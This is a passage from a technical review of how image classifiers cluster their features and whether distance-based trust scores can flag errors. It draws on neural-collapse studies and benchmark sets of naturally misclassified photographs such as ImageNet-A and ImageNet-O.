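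They partly explain the symmetric arrangement. Suppose a designer can place the class means anywhere within a fixed distance of the origin, and each image deviates from its class mean by a small random amount. As the deviations shrink, the placement with the lowest error rate is the one described by the second property. But this derivation assumes that the spread within classes is already close to zero, so it does not explain the first property, which matters most for compactness.

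Collapse is also a matter of degree. *Trojan Cleansing with Neural Collapse* (2024) notes that its characteristics appear before the terminal phase of training and strengthen gradually during it. A network that stops training earlier may therefore have partly collapsed features, and one has to measure how far they have collapsed. Recent descriptions, such as the one in *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026), still tie collapse to late training and the last layer of features.

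### Whether test images collapse too

A trust score compares new images with training images, so tight training clusters are useful only if new images land in them. *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (Hui, Belkin and Nakkiran, 2022) distinguishes two ways test images might collapse. In strong test collapse, every test image lands on the point of its correct class (strictly, the class the best possible classifier would choose). In weak test collapse, every test image lands on one of the class points, but it may be the wrong one.

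Strong collapse is unrealistic. The definition requires it for training sets of every size, so even a network trained on only ten images would have to produce features that determine the best possible label for any new image. Weak collapse is possible in principle, because added layers could replace the features with a code for the predicted class, mapping every image to one of a few points. But standard networks map a continuous range of images to features, and Hui and colleagues thought ordinary training was unlikely to reduce that range to a few points.

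Their experiments used five datasets of small images, including CIFAR-10, and several standard networks. They trained each network far past the point where it reached zero training error, and measured the variance ratio W/B. For a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the ratio appeared to converge to zero on the training images but not on the test images. The test ratio did not become negligible for any combination of dataset and network. Even the training ratio stayed noticeably above zero in some cases, such as VGG networks on CIFAR-10.

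When Hui and colleagues increased the number of CIFAR-10 training images from 12,500 to 50,000, the test images became more tightly clustered and the training images less so. They expect the loosening of the training clusters to disappear with unlimited training time. In practice, though, tightly clustered training images are a poor sign that test images will be tightly clustered too.

New images may still land near their class when test collapse fails, because collapse is a much stricter standard than good separation. Suppose two equally common classes have means 10 units apart on a single coordinate. Each mean is then 5 units from the overall mean, so B is 25. With a variance ratio of 0.1, W is 2.5 and the typical deviation within a class is about 1.6 units. The midpoint between the classes is more than three typical deviations from either mean, so few images would cross it.

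Plots also suggest that test images of small datasets cluster. Valentim, Antunes and Lourenço (2024), in *Exploring Layerwise Adversarial Robustness Through the Lens of t-SNE*, used t-SNE to plot in two dimensions how two networks, both about 94% accurate, represented unaltered CIFAR-10 test images. In the last layer, the images formed groups by true label. t-SNE tries to keep close points together but distorts larger distances, so the plots are better evidence that neighboring images share a label than that each class is compact. They also show little about where the errors fall, because only about six in a hundred images are misclassified.

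Collapse could even make an unfamiliar object, such as the excavator among the school buses, harder to detect, because it removes detail that distinguishes images within a class. Hui and colleagues consider a network trained to sort the ten CIFAR-10 classes into two groups, animals and objects. If all test images collapsed to two points, a classifier using those features could get at most 20% accuracy on the original ten classes, because it could recognise only one class at each point. In their experiments with similar groupings, networks with more tightly collapsed training features were less accurate when retrained on the finer classes.

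### Earlier layers

Deep k-Nearest Neighbors and the full version of the Mahalanobis score use several layers, so they also depend on how layers before the penultimate one arrange the classes.

The soft nearest neighbour loss measures how thoroughly classes are mixed at any layer. Frosst, Papernot and Hinton (2019), in *Analyzing and Improving Representations with the Soft Nearest Neighbor Loss*, adapted it from earlier work. Imagine choosing a random neighbour for each image i in a batch of b images, with closer images more likely to be chosen. The loss is the average negative log of the probability that the neighbour has the same label:

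L = −(1/b) Σᵢ log [ Σⱼ exp(−‖hᵢ − hⱼ‖²/T) / Σₖ exp(−‖hᵢ − hₖ‖²/T) ]

The sum over j covers the other images with the same label as i, and the sum over k covers every image except i. The temperature T sets how quickly an image's influence fades with distance. At a low temperature, only the closest images matter.

Like nearest-neighbour accuracy, this loss mainly measures purity. Frosst and colleagues point out that a class can form several widely separated clusters and still have a low loss. In the earlier example of two groups of buses with the lorries between them, the loss at T = 1 is almost zero, because every image is close to another image of its own class. For the overlapping huskies and wolves with the distant buses, the loss is 2.26. Choosing neighbours regardless of distance would give 1.61, so in that example nearby images predict the label worse than random ones do.

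The loss depends on the temperature T, which has to suit the scale of the distances in each layer. In their main analysis, Frosst and colleagues therefore search for the temperature that gives the lowest loss. In a side experiment on handwritten digits, they fixed the temperature at 100 and got losses of 1.39 and 0.75 in two convolutional layers, 1.75 in the fully connected layer just before the logits, and 0.13 for the logits. For comparison, the loss is about 2.3 when ten equally common classes are completely mixed. The high loss in the fully connected layer may partly reflect a temperature that did not suit that layer.

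In the last block of a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, mixing fell sharply in every layer early in training. It then rose again in all of them except the block's final layer, where it kept falling. Similarly, across the whole network, mixing stayed about constant or increased in the first three blocks and fell steadily only in the last. Frosst and colleagues suggest that the earlier layers learn features that several classes share. For example, a feature that responds to wheels helps to recognise both cars and lorries, and it brings the two classes closer together. Mixing in an early layer is therefore not necessarily a fault. When they trained networks to increase it in the hidden layers, accuracy rose slightly.

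In a small network trained on handwritten digits, by contrast, the classes became less mixed during training. Frosst and colleagues attribute this to the digits being easier to separate, even as raw pixels.

Parker, Onal and colleagues (2023) found clustering earlier in the network. In *Neural Collapse in the Intermediate Hidden Layers of Classification Neural Networks*, they tested a fully connected network, a VGG-11 and a ResNet-18 on five datasets. The spread within classes fell mostly in the earlier layers and then levelled off, while the angles between class means continued to widen through the whole network. So an early layer may already group each class fairly tightly while neighbouring classes are still too close together.

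Parker and colleagues also assigned each training image to the nearest class mean at each layer and compared the result with the network's final output. On handwritten digits and house numbers, the two agreed completely before the last layers. On CIFAR-100, they agreed completely only in the final layers, and the spread within classes showed no significant decrease over training, unlike on the other datasets. Since ImageNet has ten times as many classes as CIFAR-100, results on digits are a weak basis for expecting early clusters there. *On the Implicit Bias Towards Minimal Depth of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) studied networks trained on CIFAR-10 and two simpler datasets. In networks deeper than a certain threshold, the nearest-mean rule separated the classes almost perfectly in all of the top layers.

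The CIFAR-10 findings conflict less than they appear to. Frosst and colleagues measured whether close neighbours share a label, while Parker and colleagues measured spread and the positions of class means. A class can become tighter overall while images near its edge still have many neighbours from other classes. Parker and colleagues also trained differently, continuing into the terminal phase and using squared error instead of cross-entropy, partly because squared error produces stronger collapse. They measured only training images and left test images for future work.

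Hui and colleagues saw a related pattern in a network with three hidden layers trained on 1,000 handwritten digits. The last hidden layer collapsed first and most strongly, the middle one later and less, and the first one least. They call this preliminary evidence, and it is unclear whether the earlier layers would collapse fully with more training.

A method that uses many layers can tolerate some of this mixing. Deep k-Nearest Neighbors is calibrated on ordinary images, so mixed labels in an early layer don't necessarily make an image look suspicious. But the more mixed a layer is for ordinary images, the less its neighbours help detect a wrong label. Images also vary in prediction depth, the depth at which their neighbours settle on the predicted label.

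### Which training images support a test image

The geometry around test images gives more direct evidence of purity. Yousefzadeh (2022), in *Decision Boundaries and Convex Hulls in the Feature Space*, studied the convex hull of the training set, which is the set of all weighted averages of training images. For a test image with features h, he found the closest point of the hull by choosing weights αᵢ that minimise

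‖Σᵢ αᵢhᵢ − h‖², with every αᵢ ≥ 0 and Σᵢ αᵢ = 1

In feature space, 78% of the training images with weights above zero had the same label as the test image, compared with 27% when Yousefzadeh repeated the procedure with raw pixels. Choosing images at random from the dataset, CIFAR-10, would give 10%, because it has ten equally common classes.

For the first test image, a cat, the four training images with the largest weights in pixel space were a cat, a car, a deer and a dog. In feature space, all four were cats.

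This is good evidence that training makes the surroundings of an image purer, but it comes from only one 20-layer network with 64 features in its last hidden layer. The measure also differs from nearest-neighbour accuracy, because a hull includes points between distant training images, so a support image need not be close to the test image. The result therefore cannot show that classes are compact, since a class split into two distant groups could supply all the support images for a point in the gap between them.

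The network's errors also cannot explain all of the impurity. Its test accuracy was above 90%. If every test image had the same number of support images, misclassified images would account for less than 10 of the 22 percentage points, even if none of their support images had the right label. The rest would come from correctly classified images, so an image can get the right label while some of its support comes from other classes.

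All test images lay outside the hull in both pixel space and feature space, but for most of them this is not a sign of unfamiliarity. In feature space, 78.3% of test images were closer to the hull than to the nearest decision boundary (a separate measurement from the 78% above). The cat was 0.51 units from the hull and 2.55 from the boundary. Moving the test images to their closest points on the hull in feature space did not change the network's accuracy, whereas doing the same in pixel space reduced it to 33%.

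Yousefzadeh also drew a ball around each image in feature space, just large enough to touch the nearest decision boundary, so every point inside gets the same predicted class. On average, a ball contained about 297 other images, but only about half of the balls around training images contained any. The training set therefore has dense areas, but also many images with empty balls, because they are either isolated or close to a boundary. About 68% of test images fell inside at least one training image's ball. A distance-based score has more nearby reference points for images in the dense areas than for the others.

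### Extreme training features

A stored training image that lies far from its own class may also make unfamiliar images near it look familiar. In *Feature Bank Enhancement for Distance-based Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2025) looked for such cases in the penultimate layer of a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet.

Liu and colleagues treated each of the network's features separately. For feature j, they computed the mean μⱼ over all training images and set a cutoff dⱼ at a chosen percentile of the distances |zᵢⱼ − μⱼ|, where zᵢⱼ is the value of feature j for training image i. Values within the cutoff are typical and those beyond it are extreme. They then compared average distances in one feature, using iNaturalist photographs as the unfamiliar images that resemble the training data. Typical training values were closer to the values of ordinary ImageNet images than to those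 of the iNaturalist images, while extreme training values were closer to those of the iNaturalist images.

The finding covers only average distances in one feature, while a distance-based score combines all 2,048. The percentile rule also labels a share of values as extreme however well the classes cluster. The cutoff is relative to the mean of all classes together, so an extreme value is not evidence that its class is scattered. For example, a feature that responds to stripes will be near zero for most images and high for zebras, so the zebra values will be extreme even if all zebras are close to each other.

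The remedy, Feature Bank Enhancement, tests whether extreme values matter in practice. It leaves the network unchanged and moves each extreme stored value to the nearest end of its feature's typical range. If a feature has a mean of 0.4 and a cutoff of 0.9 on either side, the range is −0.5 to 1.3, so a stored value of 2.0 becomes 1.3.

With the k-th-neighbour score, this reduced the share of iNaturalist images wrongly accepted (the FPR95) from 30.4% by 5.65 percentage points. The FPR95 of NNGuide, which combines neighbour distances with a score from the classifier, fell from 12.2% to 8.7% on iNaturalist and from 27.9% to 25.3% on average over five sources of unfamiliar images. On CIFAR-10, its average fell from 9.6% to 8.7%.

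These gains suggest that extreme values distort distances, but they do not show how many training images are misplaced. The choice of iNaturalist also limits the result. In Liu and colleagues' table, the k-th-neighbour score wrongly accepted more of the scene photographs (51.1% for SUN and 60.7% for Places) than of the iNaturalist images, although they treat iNaturalist as the case close to the training data. They also simulate a simplified version of the method, with Gaussian values for known images and skewed values for unfamiliar ones. In the simulation, clipping the most extreme 5% of training values made known images more likely to be closer than unfamiliar ones. The simulation assumes that values for unfamiliar images are more widely spread, so it is not independent evidence that they are.

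### How far the premise holds

The premise is safest for the penultimate layer of a network trained well past zero training error on a modest number of balanced classes. In that setting, a single mean per class summarizes the training images reasonably well. In earlier layers, the evidence is good for digits and house numbers but weak for CIFAR-100, and for CIFAR-10 it depends on whether one measures spread or mixing.

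On ImageNet, collapse depends heavily on how the network is trained. Papyan and colleagues observed it with 600 images per class, no augmentation and 300 passes through the data. Networks trained on very large collections may not complete even one pass, and Hui and colleagues note that such networks will not show collapse on their training sets even if they perform equally well. The gain that Sun and colleagues obtained from supervised contrastive training is another reason to doubt that standard ImageNet training produces equally tight clusters. Purity in the last layer does not require full collapse, so scores based on individual neighbours are better supported than those based on class means.

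## What natural adversarial images are and how they are collected

By the end of training, a network labels almost all of its training images correctly, so tight training clusters are weak evidence about where its errors land. Testing where they land requires many photographs that a classifier gets wrong. Natural adversarial images are one source. Researchers collect them by running a classifier on unaltered photographs and keeping clear ones that it mislabels.

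Natural adversarial images are unaltered, unlike perturbed and corrupted images. The changes in a perturbed image are computed using the classifier, while those in a corrupted image, such as blur or added noise, don't depend on it. Either kind of altered image can be compared with its original to measure how far its features moved, but a natural adversarial image has no original to compare it with.

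Natural adversarial images also differ from rare ones. An image is rare if the training data contain few like it, whatever the classifier predicts. In *Automated Classification of Model Errors on ImageNet*, Peychev, Müller and colleagues (2024) show an untypical whistle that a network labelled "perfume". They found no strong relation between a network's accuracy on such untypical images and its overall accuracy, and concluded that these images are not inherently hard for every model. They had only 36 such images, but the result fits the point that a network can label a rare view correctly and a common one wrongly.

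Whether a photograph counts as a natural adversarial image depends on the classifier. A photograph that one network mislabels may be easy for a later one, and this has happened with many photographs since researchers collected the first large set.

### Other uses of the name

The name is older than that set and first meant something else. Rozsa, Günther and colleagues (2016), in *Are Facial Attributes Adversarially Robust?*, defined a natural adversarial image as a mislabelled image that an imperceptible change would put right. If f(x) is the label a network gives image x, and y is the correct label, there must be a change η for which

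f(x) ≠ y, f(x + η) = y and S(x + η, x) > 0.95

Here S measures how similar two images look to people, with 1 for identical images. (The paper prints the last inequality the other way round, which would admit only visible changes.)

Rozsa and colleagues trained 40 networks on photographs of faces, each to recognize one attribute, such as "young" or "wavy hair". Of the training images that the networks still misclassified, nearly 73% met this definition, and many stayed misclassified after further training. Such images lie close to a decision boundary in pixel space. But small computed changes can alter the label a standard network gives to most photographs. The definition therefore probably covers a large share of all errors, whether or not a person would find the images clear.

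A third use of the name covers errors caused by the camera. If someone photographs the same motionless object several times, the pictures differ only in noise, yet a network may label some correctly and others incorrectly. Researchers who use the name this way object that the images in ImageNet-A, the best-known set of natural adversarial images, look very different from the ones the networks trained on. This objection matters more to the argument from clustering to trust than the choice of name does. If measured distances show that ImageNet-A images are also unlike the training data in feature space, a distance-based score should flag them, and they would support the outlier premise.

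### Building ImageNet-A

Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019), in *Natural Adversarial Examples*, first chose 200 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes so that any confusion between them would be a serious error, such as mistaking a Persian cat for a candle, rather than a minor one, such as mistaking a Norwich terrier for a Norfolk terrier. They left out rare classes, classes whose appearance had changed since 2012 (such as "iPod"), vague classes ("spiral"), common backdrops ("valley") and classes that tend to overlap, such as honeycombs and bee houses. Peychev and colleagues count 77 organisms, 104 artefacts and 19 classes that are neither among the 200.

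They then downloaded photographs of each class from iNaturalist, where users post and identify wildlife, and from Flickr and the search engine DuckDuckGo, relying on user labels and tags to find them. They filtered the photographs with two ResNet-50 networks. One was trained on all 1,000 classes and then on the 200 alone. The other was trained only on the 1,000 classes, and the filter used just its logits for the 200.

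Each of the two networks classified ten crops of every photograph, and the filter discarded the photograph if any of the 20 predictions was correct. This removed many errors that depended only on framing. The filter also discarded a photograph if either network gave the correct class a probability above 15%.

That limit applies only to the correct class. A network that assigns 10% to the correct class may assign anything from just over 10% to 90% to its wrong answer. Peychev and colleagues describe the images as causing high-confidence errors, and many do, but the filter does not require this. ImageNet-A can therefore contain low-confidence errors, which the MSP would catch, as well as high-confidence ones.

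Some confusions, such as Persian cat with lynx, were far more common than others. To vary the errors, Hendrycks and colleagues allowed each confusion at most 15 times in the shortlist. Graduate students then selected valid, high-quality images that showed only one of the classes. They memorised the class list to do this, because many photographs contain objects from several classes.

The dragonfly class shows how much each step removed. Of the 81,413 images downloaded, 8,925 (11%) passed the ResNet-50 filter. The cap of 15 images per confusion cut these to 1,452, so the networks must have mistaken dragonflies for at least 97 different classes. The students kept 80 images, about one in a thousand of those downloaded.

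The 11% and the 80 don't estimate how often natural adversarial dragonflies occur. The 8,925 images may include wrongly tagged photographs and some in which nobody could make out a dragonfly. The final count of 80 depended on how much time the students had, and Hendrycks and colleagues say that hundreds more of the shortlisted images would have qualified.

The finished set has 7,500 images. Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that their graduate students label about 90% of them correctly. This is good evidence that trained people can recognise most of the images, but the estimate does not cover people who have not studied the classes. *Beyond Standard Benchmarks* (2026), an audit of models that process images and text together, repeats the 90% figure but also calls the images "inherently ambiguous or misclassified". At 90% accuracy, even the students would mislabel about 750 images, so a minority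 may well be ambiguous.

### What the images look like to a network

After viewing tens of thousands of candidates, Hendrycks and colleagues described several recurring errors. Networks apply some classes too broadly, labelling metal as a sundial or thin radiating lines as a harvestman, a long-legged relative of spiders. They also rely on backgrounds and on objects that often appear with a class, predicting a shovel from snow or a hummingbird from a hummingbird feeder. In a video of a swimming alligator, the predictions changed from frame to frame and included a cliff, a lynx and a fox squirrel. These observations are informal, but they make it plausible that a misclassified image shares visual features with the class the network predicts.

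The set as a whole also differs from ImageNet. Hendrycks and colleagues measured this with the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which computes features for two sets of images and compares their means μ and covariance matrices Σ:

FID = ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + Tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½)

Tr adds up the diagonal entries of a matrix. The FID is about 1 between ImageNet's validation and test sets, and about 50 between either of them and ImageNet-A.

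FID compares whole sets of images, not single images, so this large difference does not establish the objection that ImageNet-A images are too unlike the training data. Suppose that images form two narrow clusters at 0 and 10 on a single coordinate. One set has 90% of its images in the cluster at 0, and the other has 90% in the cluster at 10. The means are then 1 and 9 and the variances are equal, so the FID is 64, even though every image in both sets lies inside a cluster. ImageNet-A images could therefore lie among ordinary training images even with an FID of 50.

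### Building ImageNet-O

ImageNet-A contains only known classes. For unknown ones, Hendrycks and colleagues built a companion set, ImageNet-O, from ImageNet-22K, a larger collection with about 22,000 classes. They removed all images in the 1,000 standard classes, ran a ResNet-50 on the rest, and kept the images that the network assigned to a standard class with high confidence. They again selected clear images by hand, which left 2,000. Like ImageNet-A, ImageNet-O uses 200 of the standard classes as the known data, though not the same 200.

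Hendrycks and colleagues chose ImageNet-22K as the source for ImageNet-O because it was collected in the same way as the standard ImageNet set, so the unknown images differ from the standard ones mainly in what they show. For instance, the standard classes include triceratops, and ImageNet-O has images of *Tyrannosaurus rex*. Earlier tests of OOD detection for ImageNet networks used close-up textures, scenes or artificial blobs as the unknown images. These differ from ImageNet photographs in many ways besides their subject, and Hendrycks and colleagues point out that a detector can recognise some of them from simple pixel statistics. ImageNet-O is a trivial test for a network trained on ImageNet-22K, because its training data already included the unknown classes.

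The ImageNet-O filter selects images with a high MSP, so the MSP of a ResNet-50 is bound to be a poor trust score on that set. The ImageNet-A filter selects images that the classifier mislabels, whatever its confidence. Neither filter uses distances between features, so a distance-based trust score could in principle succeed on both sets, and if it failed, the selection would not be the direct cause.

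### The selection objection

The photographs in ImageNet-A were chosen because two filter networks, one of them ResNet-50, mislabel them, so both networks score zero on the set. The set is informative about classifiers in general only if other networks also fail on it.

Hendrycks and colleagues therefore tested networks that took no part in the selection. Ordinary classifiers usually label at least 90% of normal ImageNet photographs from the same 200 classes correctly, and guessing would give 0.5%. A newly trained ResNet-50 reached 2.17%. That is weak evidence that the images are hard for classifiers in general, because the network has the same design as the filters and trained on the same data. But VGG-16, which has an older design, reached only 2.63%, and DenseNet-121 reached 2.16%. DeiT-base, a transformer, did best at 28.2%, still about 60 points below the usual level on ordinary photographs.

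This is convincing evidence that the errors are not accidents of two particular networks, but the selection still has some effect. AlexNet makes far more errors than ResNet-50 on ordinary images, yet it scored 1.77% on ImageNet-A, nearly the same as ResNet-50. This is partly because both scores are close to zero, but the filter probably also lowers the scores of networks that resemble ResNet-50. ImageNet-A is therefore a poor basis for ranking ResNet-50 against other designs.

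Test sets collected without using a model to select the images provide independent support. One is ObjectNet, for which paid workers photographed objects from varied angles and against varied backgrounds, as Borji (2023) recounts in *Diverse, Difficult, and Odd Instances (D2O)*. The leading networks of the time scored 40 to 45 points lower on it than on ImageNet.

Borji objects that sets like ImageNet-A measure worst-case accuracy and underestimate how well models do on average. His own test set, D2O, has 8,060 images, a mix of easy and hard, in 36 categories, 29 of which overlap with ImageNet. Ten networks averaged around 30% accuracy on it, compared with about 5% on the ImageNet-A images from 11 shared categories. The best network reached around 60% on D2O and around 40% on the ImageNet-A images. He attributes part of the gap to clutter in ImageNet-A, where it is often unclear which object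 is the main one. Accuracy rose when he cropped the images to the object.

D2O is not a sample of everyday photographs either, since it includes drawings, computer-generated images and objects he chose for their oddness. But his complaint is fair, because ImageNet-A can show that many networks share a kind of error but not how often a classifier in normal use will encounter images that cause it.

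Errors on ImageNet-A are also more likely than ordinary errors to put an image into an unrelated class. Peychev and colleagues automatically sorted the errors of 962 models by likely cause. Confusions between closely related classes explained up to 88% of a model's errors on organisms in ImageNet, but at most 47% in ImageNet-A, partly because ImageNet-A leaves out many closely related classes. Even for the best models, about half of the errors on ImageNet-A matched none of the causes in the scheme. Findings about where ImageNet-A images land may therefore not apply to ordinary errors.

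### Early attempts to raise accuracy

Changing the training images helped little. Hendrycks and colleagues started from the ResNet-50 with 2.17% accuracy. Training on perturbed adversarial images lowered accuracy to 1.68%, so learning to resist perturbations did not help the model resist natural adversarial images. Of the other techniques, CutMix, which pastes part of one training image into another, reached the highest accuracy, 7.3%.

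Training first on more data, the roughly 14 million images of ImageNet-21K, helped somewhat more and raised the same network's accuracy to 11.41%. Training on ImageNet-A itself did not help. After further training on 80% of the set, 6,000 images it had misclassified, the ResNet-50 still scored below 2% on the rest.

The largest gains came from changes in design. Enlarging the ResNet from 50 to 152 layers raised accuracy to 6.1%. Res2Net, a redesign of ResNet that processes features at several scales within each block, reached 14.6% with 50 layers and 22.4% with 152. DeiT-base did better still, but its transformer design may not account for all of the improvement, because its training included mixing images together, which had also helped the ResNet-50.

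Low scores on ImageNet-A remained common for years. Of the 962 models that Peychev and colleagues studied, 801 scored below 30%. Many models with less than 80% accuracy on ImageNet scored close to zero on ImageNet-A. Above that level, accuracy on ImageNet-A rose quickly, and the number of parameters (a network's learned settings) seemed to be the main reason.

### Scores since 2025

The strongest image models now label most of ImageNet-A correctly. *Perception Encoder* (2025) introduces a family of models trained on 5.4 billion images with text from the web. They classify images zero-shot, without training on ImageNet labels, by comparing an image's features with features computed from each class name and picking the best match. The table gives their accuracy in per cent and that of SigLIP and SigLIP 2, two other families trained on images and text.

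| Model | Parameters (billions) | ImageNet | ImageNet-A |
|---|---|---|---|
| SigLIP, base | 0.1 | 76.2 | 45.1 |
| SigLIP 2, base | 0.1 | 78.2 | 55.0 |
| Perception Encoder, base | 0.1 | 78.4 | 62.4 |
| SigLIP, large | 0.3 | 82.1 | 76.5 |
| SigLIP 2, large | 0.3 | 83.1 | 84.3 |
| Perception Encoder, large | 0.3 | 83.5 | 89.0 |
| SigLIP 2, giant | 1.1 | 85.0 | 90.5 |
| Perception Encoder, largest | 1.9 | 85.4 | 92.6 |

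The top score of 92.6% is above the 90% that Hendrycks and colleagues estimated for people. The same model scores lower on ImageNet, partly because ImageNet has five times as many classes and many of them are hard to tell apart.

The smallest SigLIP model scores 76.2% on ImageNet, about the same as a standard ResNet-50, but it labels 45.1% of ImageNet-A correctly, compared with 2.17% for the ResNet-50. Two networks can therefore be equally accurate on ordinary photographs and differ greatly on natural adversarial ones. Some of the difference comes from building ImageNet-A out of ResNet-50's errors, and some probably comes from SigLIP's training on billions of varied images. Those training images may include some of the ImageNet-A photographs, which came from public websites.

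The rows differ in image resolution as well as model size. The larger versions of Perception Encoder receive higher-resolution images, which should help with small objects in cluttered scenes.

A second kind of test, the linear probe, is closer to the clustering assumption. It leaves a network's features unchanged and trains only a final linear step on them, like the one that produces the logits. *DINOv3* (2025) reports the ImageNet-A accuracy of probes trained on the standard ImageNet training images. The probe for DINOv3, which learned its features from images alone, reached 86.9%, compared with 89.0% for the largest Perception Encoder, 84.6% for SigLIP 2 and 81.7% for the older DINOv2.

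In these feature spaces, boundaries learned from ordinary photographs put most natural adversarial images on the correct side. Good features are enough for this, without training on hard examples. But an image can be on the correct side of a linear boundary and still lie outside its class's cluster.

Models with similar scores on ImageNet can differ widely on ImageNet-A. Franca, another network that learned without labels, scores 84.8% on ImageNet, 4.5 points below Perception Encoder's 89.3%. On ImageNet-A it scores 56.5%, which is 32.5 points below Perception Encoder.

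### Wrong labels and newer sets

Selecting images that a classifier gets wrong tends to collect mislabelled images too, and these make up a larger share of the apparent errors as accuracy rises. Suppose that 200 of 10,000 downloaded images have the wrong label and that a classifier "fails" on all of these because it recognises the true object. If it also fails on 980 of the 9,800 correctly labelled images, the filter keeps 1,180 images, and 17% of them have wrong labels, up from 2% before filtering. Human reviewers then have to remove the mislabelled images.

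For ImageNet-A, the review seems to have worked fairly well. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) had two judges assess 600 of its images. Both judges called 4.0% mislabelled, and at least one did so for 15.8%. If the 4.0% rate holds for the whole set, about 300 images are mislabelled. The best Perception Encoder model's answer differs from the official label on about 555 images, so more than half of its counted errors could be correct answers.

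Wrong labels also distort tests of trust scores. If a network correctly recognises an object whose official label is wrong, the image should lie close to training images of the predicted class. A distance-based score will therefore rate the prediction as trustworthy, and the test will count this as a missed error. A few per cent of such images cannot explain a score's complete failure, but they limit how well any score can perform.

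Wrong labels are much more common in ImageNet-Hard, a newer set of 10,980 images. Its makers searched several ImageNet-like datasets for images that none of their models labelled correctly, however they cropped or zoomed. *Hard or Mislabeled?* estimates that 36% of the images in ImageNet-Hard have wrong labels. In the half that comes from ImageNet, the share measured directly from an existing relabelling is about a third, but both judges called only 17% of that half mislabelled. If the judges miss errors at a similar rate in ImageNet-A, the 4.0% figure there is too low.

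ImageNet-Major collects images that leading models misclassify for no apparent reason. It starts from an expert review. According to Peychev and colleagues, a panel examined 676 mistakes that two leading models still made on ImageNet. In 298 cases, the model was right, the image was ambiguous or the official label was faulty.

Natural adversarial images also exist for models that answer questions about pictures. Each item in *NaturalBench* (2024) combines two natural photographs with two questions, and each question has a different correct answer for each photograph, so a model that ignores the pictures cannot do well. The collection method does not target any particular question-answering model, which avoids the main weakness of ImageNet-A's selection. Leading models still fail on questions that people find easy.

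## Where misread images of a known class land

The second premise of the argument from clustering to trust is that new images of a class land where its training images lie. This premise fails almost by definition for misread images. In a fully collapsed network, the last layer picks the class with the nearest mean, so the features of every misread image are closer to the mean of the wrong class than to the mean of its own. If the network labels a lynx "park bench", for example, the image's features are closer to the average park bench than to the average lynx.

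Most networks collapse only partly, but a weaker version of the point applies to any network that labels all its training images correctly. The last layer divides feature space into one zone per class, and the zone for park benches contains no training image of a lynx. A lynx image misread as a park bench therefore lies in a zone with no training lynxes, although some may be just across the boundary.

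Accuracy on new images measures how often a classifier misreads images of a known class. A trust score also depends on where a misread image lies within the wrong class's region, and on whether earlier layers still group it with its true class.

### Three landing places

A misread image can land inside the region of the wrong class, between regions, or far from all of them. In the earlier example for the Trust Score, class A has its mean at (0, 0) and class B at (4, 0). Suppose another image of class A lies at (3.6, 0.3) and the classifier predicts B. The image is 0.5 from the mean of B and 3.61 from the mean of A, so the ratio is 7.2. This error therefore scores as more trustworthy on both measures than the correct prediction at (0.5, 0.5).

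The table compares four images, all of class A. The last column gives the softmax probability of the predicted class, assuming the two classes are equally common and Gaussian with variance 1 in each direction.

| Position | Where it lies | Prediction | Distance to predicted mean | Ratio | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.5) | in the region of A | A | 0.71 | 5.0 | 0.998 |
| (2.1, 0) | between the regions | B | 1.90 | 1.1 | 0.60 |
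| (2.5, 20) | far from both | B | 20.06 | 1.0 | 0.88 |
| (3.6, 0.3) | in the region of B | B | 0.50 | 7.2 | 0.998 |

The ratio flags both the image between the regions and the distant image. Distance easily flags the distant image, and the softmax probability is lowest for the image between the regions. None of these scores flags the misread image at (3.6, 0.3). A real image of class B at that point would have the same features, so any score computed from those features alone would be the same for both images. Only other information, such as features from an earlier layer, could separate them.

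### Measurements in feature space

No study found so far reports the neighbour labels of ImageNet-A images or their distances to class means, so most of the evidence about where these images land is indirect.

The closest test measures linear separation at different layers. Uselis and Oh (2025), in *Intermediate Layer Classifiers for OOD generalization*, trained linear probes on each layer of several ImageNet networks, using ordinary ImageNet images. If only the last layers misplaced natural adversarial images, a probe on an earlier layer should do much better on ImageNet-A than the probe on the penultimate layer. The best earlier layer was ahead by only 0.91 percentage points on average. Even this lead is probably too high, because Uselis and Oh chose the best layer by its accuracy on the test images.

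The method can detect large differences between layers. On CelebA, a set of celebrity portraits, the task was to recognise hair colour, scored by accuracy on the worst-performing combination of hair colour and gender. The probe on the penultimate layer reached 56.0%, and the best probe on an earlier layer reached 82.0%. The result for ImageNet-A therefore suggests that most of its images are already on the wrong side of the boundary in the earlier layers. But a linear probe can miss local structure, since a misread image might have several neighbours of its true class and still lie on the wrong side of a flat boundary.

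Uselis and Oh also measured distances, though not for ImageNet-A. For a group such as blond men, they compared new images with training images of the same group:

s = |1 − D(train, test) / D(train, train)|

D is the average squared distance between pairs of images, one from each set. If D is 2 among the training images and 3 between training and test images, the score s is 0.5. A score of zero means new images are, on average, as far from the training images as the training images are from each other. In two sets of celebrity portraits, rare groups had much higher scores in the penultimate layer than in earlier ones. Uselis and Oh take this to mean that new images of these groups land farther from the training images.

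This is direct evidence against the second premise for rare kinds of a known class. One possible cause, which Uselis and Oh also suggest, is that the network memorises the few training images of a rare group. It could then pull them into a tight cluster, leaving new images of that group outside. The score doesn't measure the distance to other classes, so these images could be in any of the three landing places.

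For corrupted images, the layer with the most compact classes is not always the best one for classification. In a ResNet-18 tested on corrupted CIFAR-10 images, the spread within classes, relative to the distance between them, was lowest in the penultimate layer. But when Uselis and Oh trained probes on some of the corrupted images and tested them on others, accuracy was 69.9% with the penultimate layer and 75.3% with a layer two steps earlier. The earlier layer had eight times as many features, but it kept most of its lead, with an accuracy of 74.6%, when they reduced both layers to 512 features.

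*Strike (with) a Pose* (2018) directly examines the neighbours of misread images, although its images were computer renderings of familiar objects in unusual poses, chosen because a network misread them. A search using AlexNet's features found nothing that looked similar among about 1,300 training images of the true class. In a second search, of all 50,000 ImageNet validation images, the five nearest were sometimes from the wrong class that the pose was meant to produce. So some images misread without any pixel perturbation land among images of the wrong class, but the searches don't show how often.

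### Whether the errors share a location

If the misread images of a class gathered in one wrong place, fine-tuning a network (training it further) on some of them could attach the right label to that place, which would help with the others. Hendrycks and colleagues fine-tuned a network on 80% of ImageNet-A, but this did not help it classify the other 20%. The true class was among the network's five highest-scoring classes for fewer than 5% of those images, and five classes picked at random from the 200 would include it 2.5% of the time.

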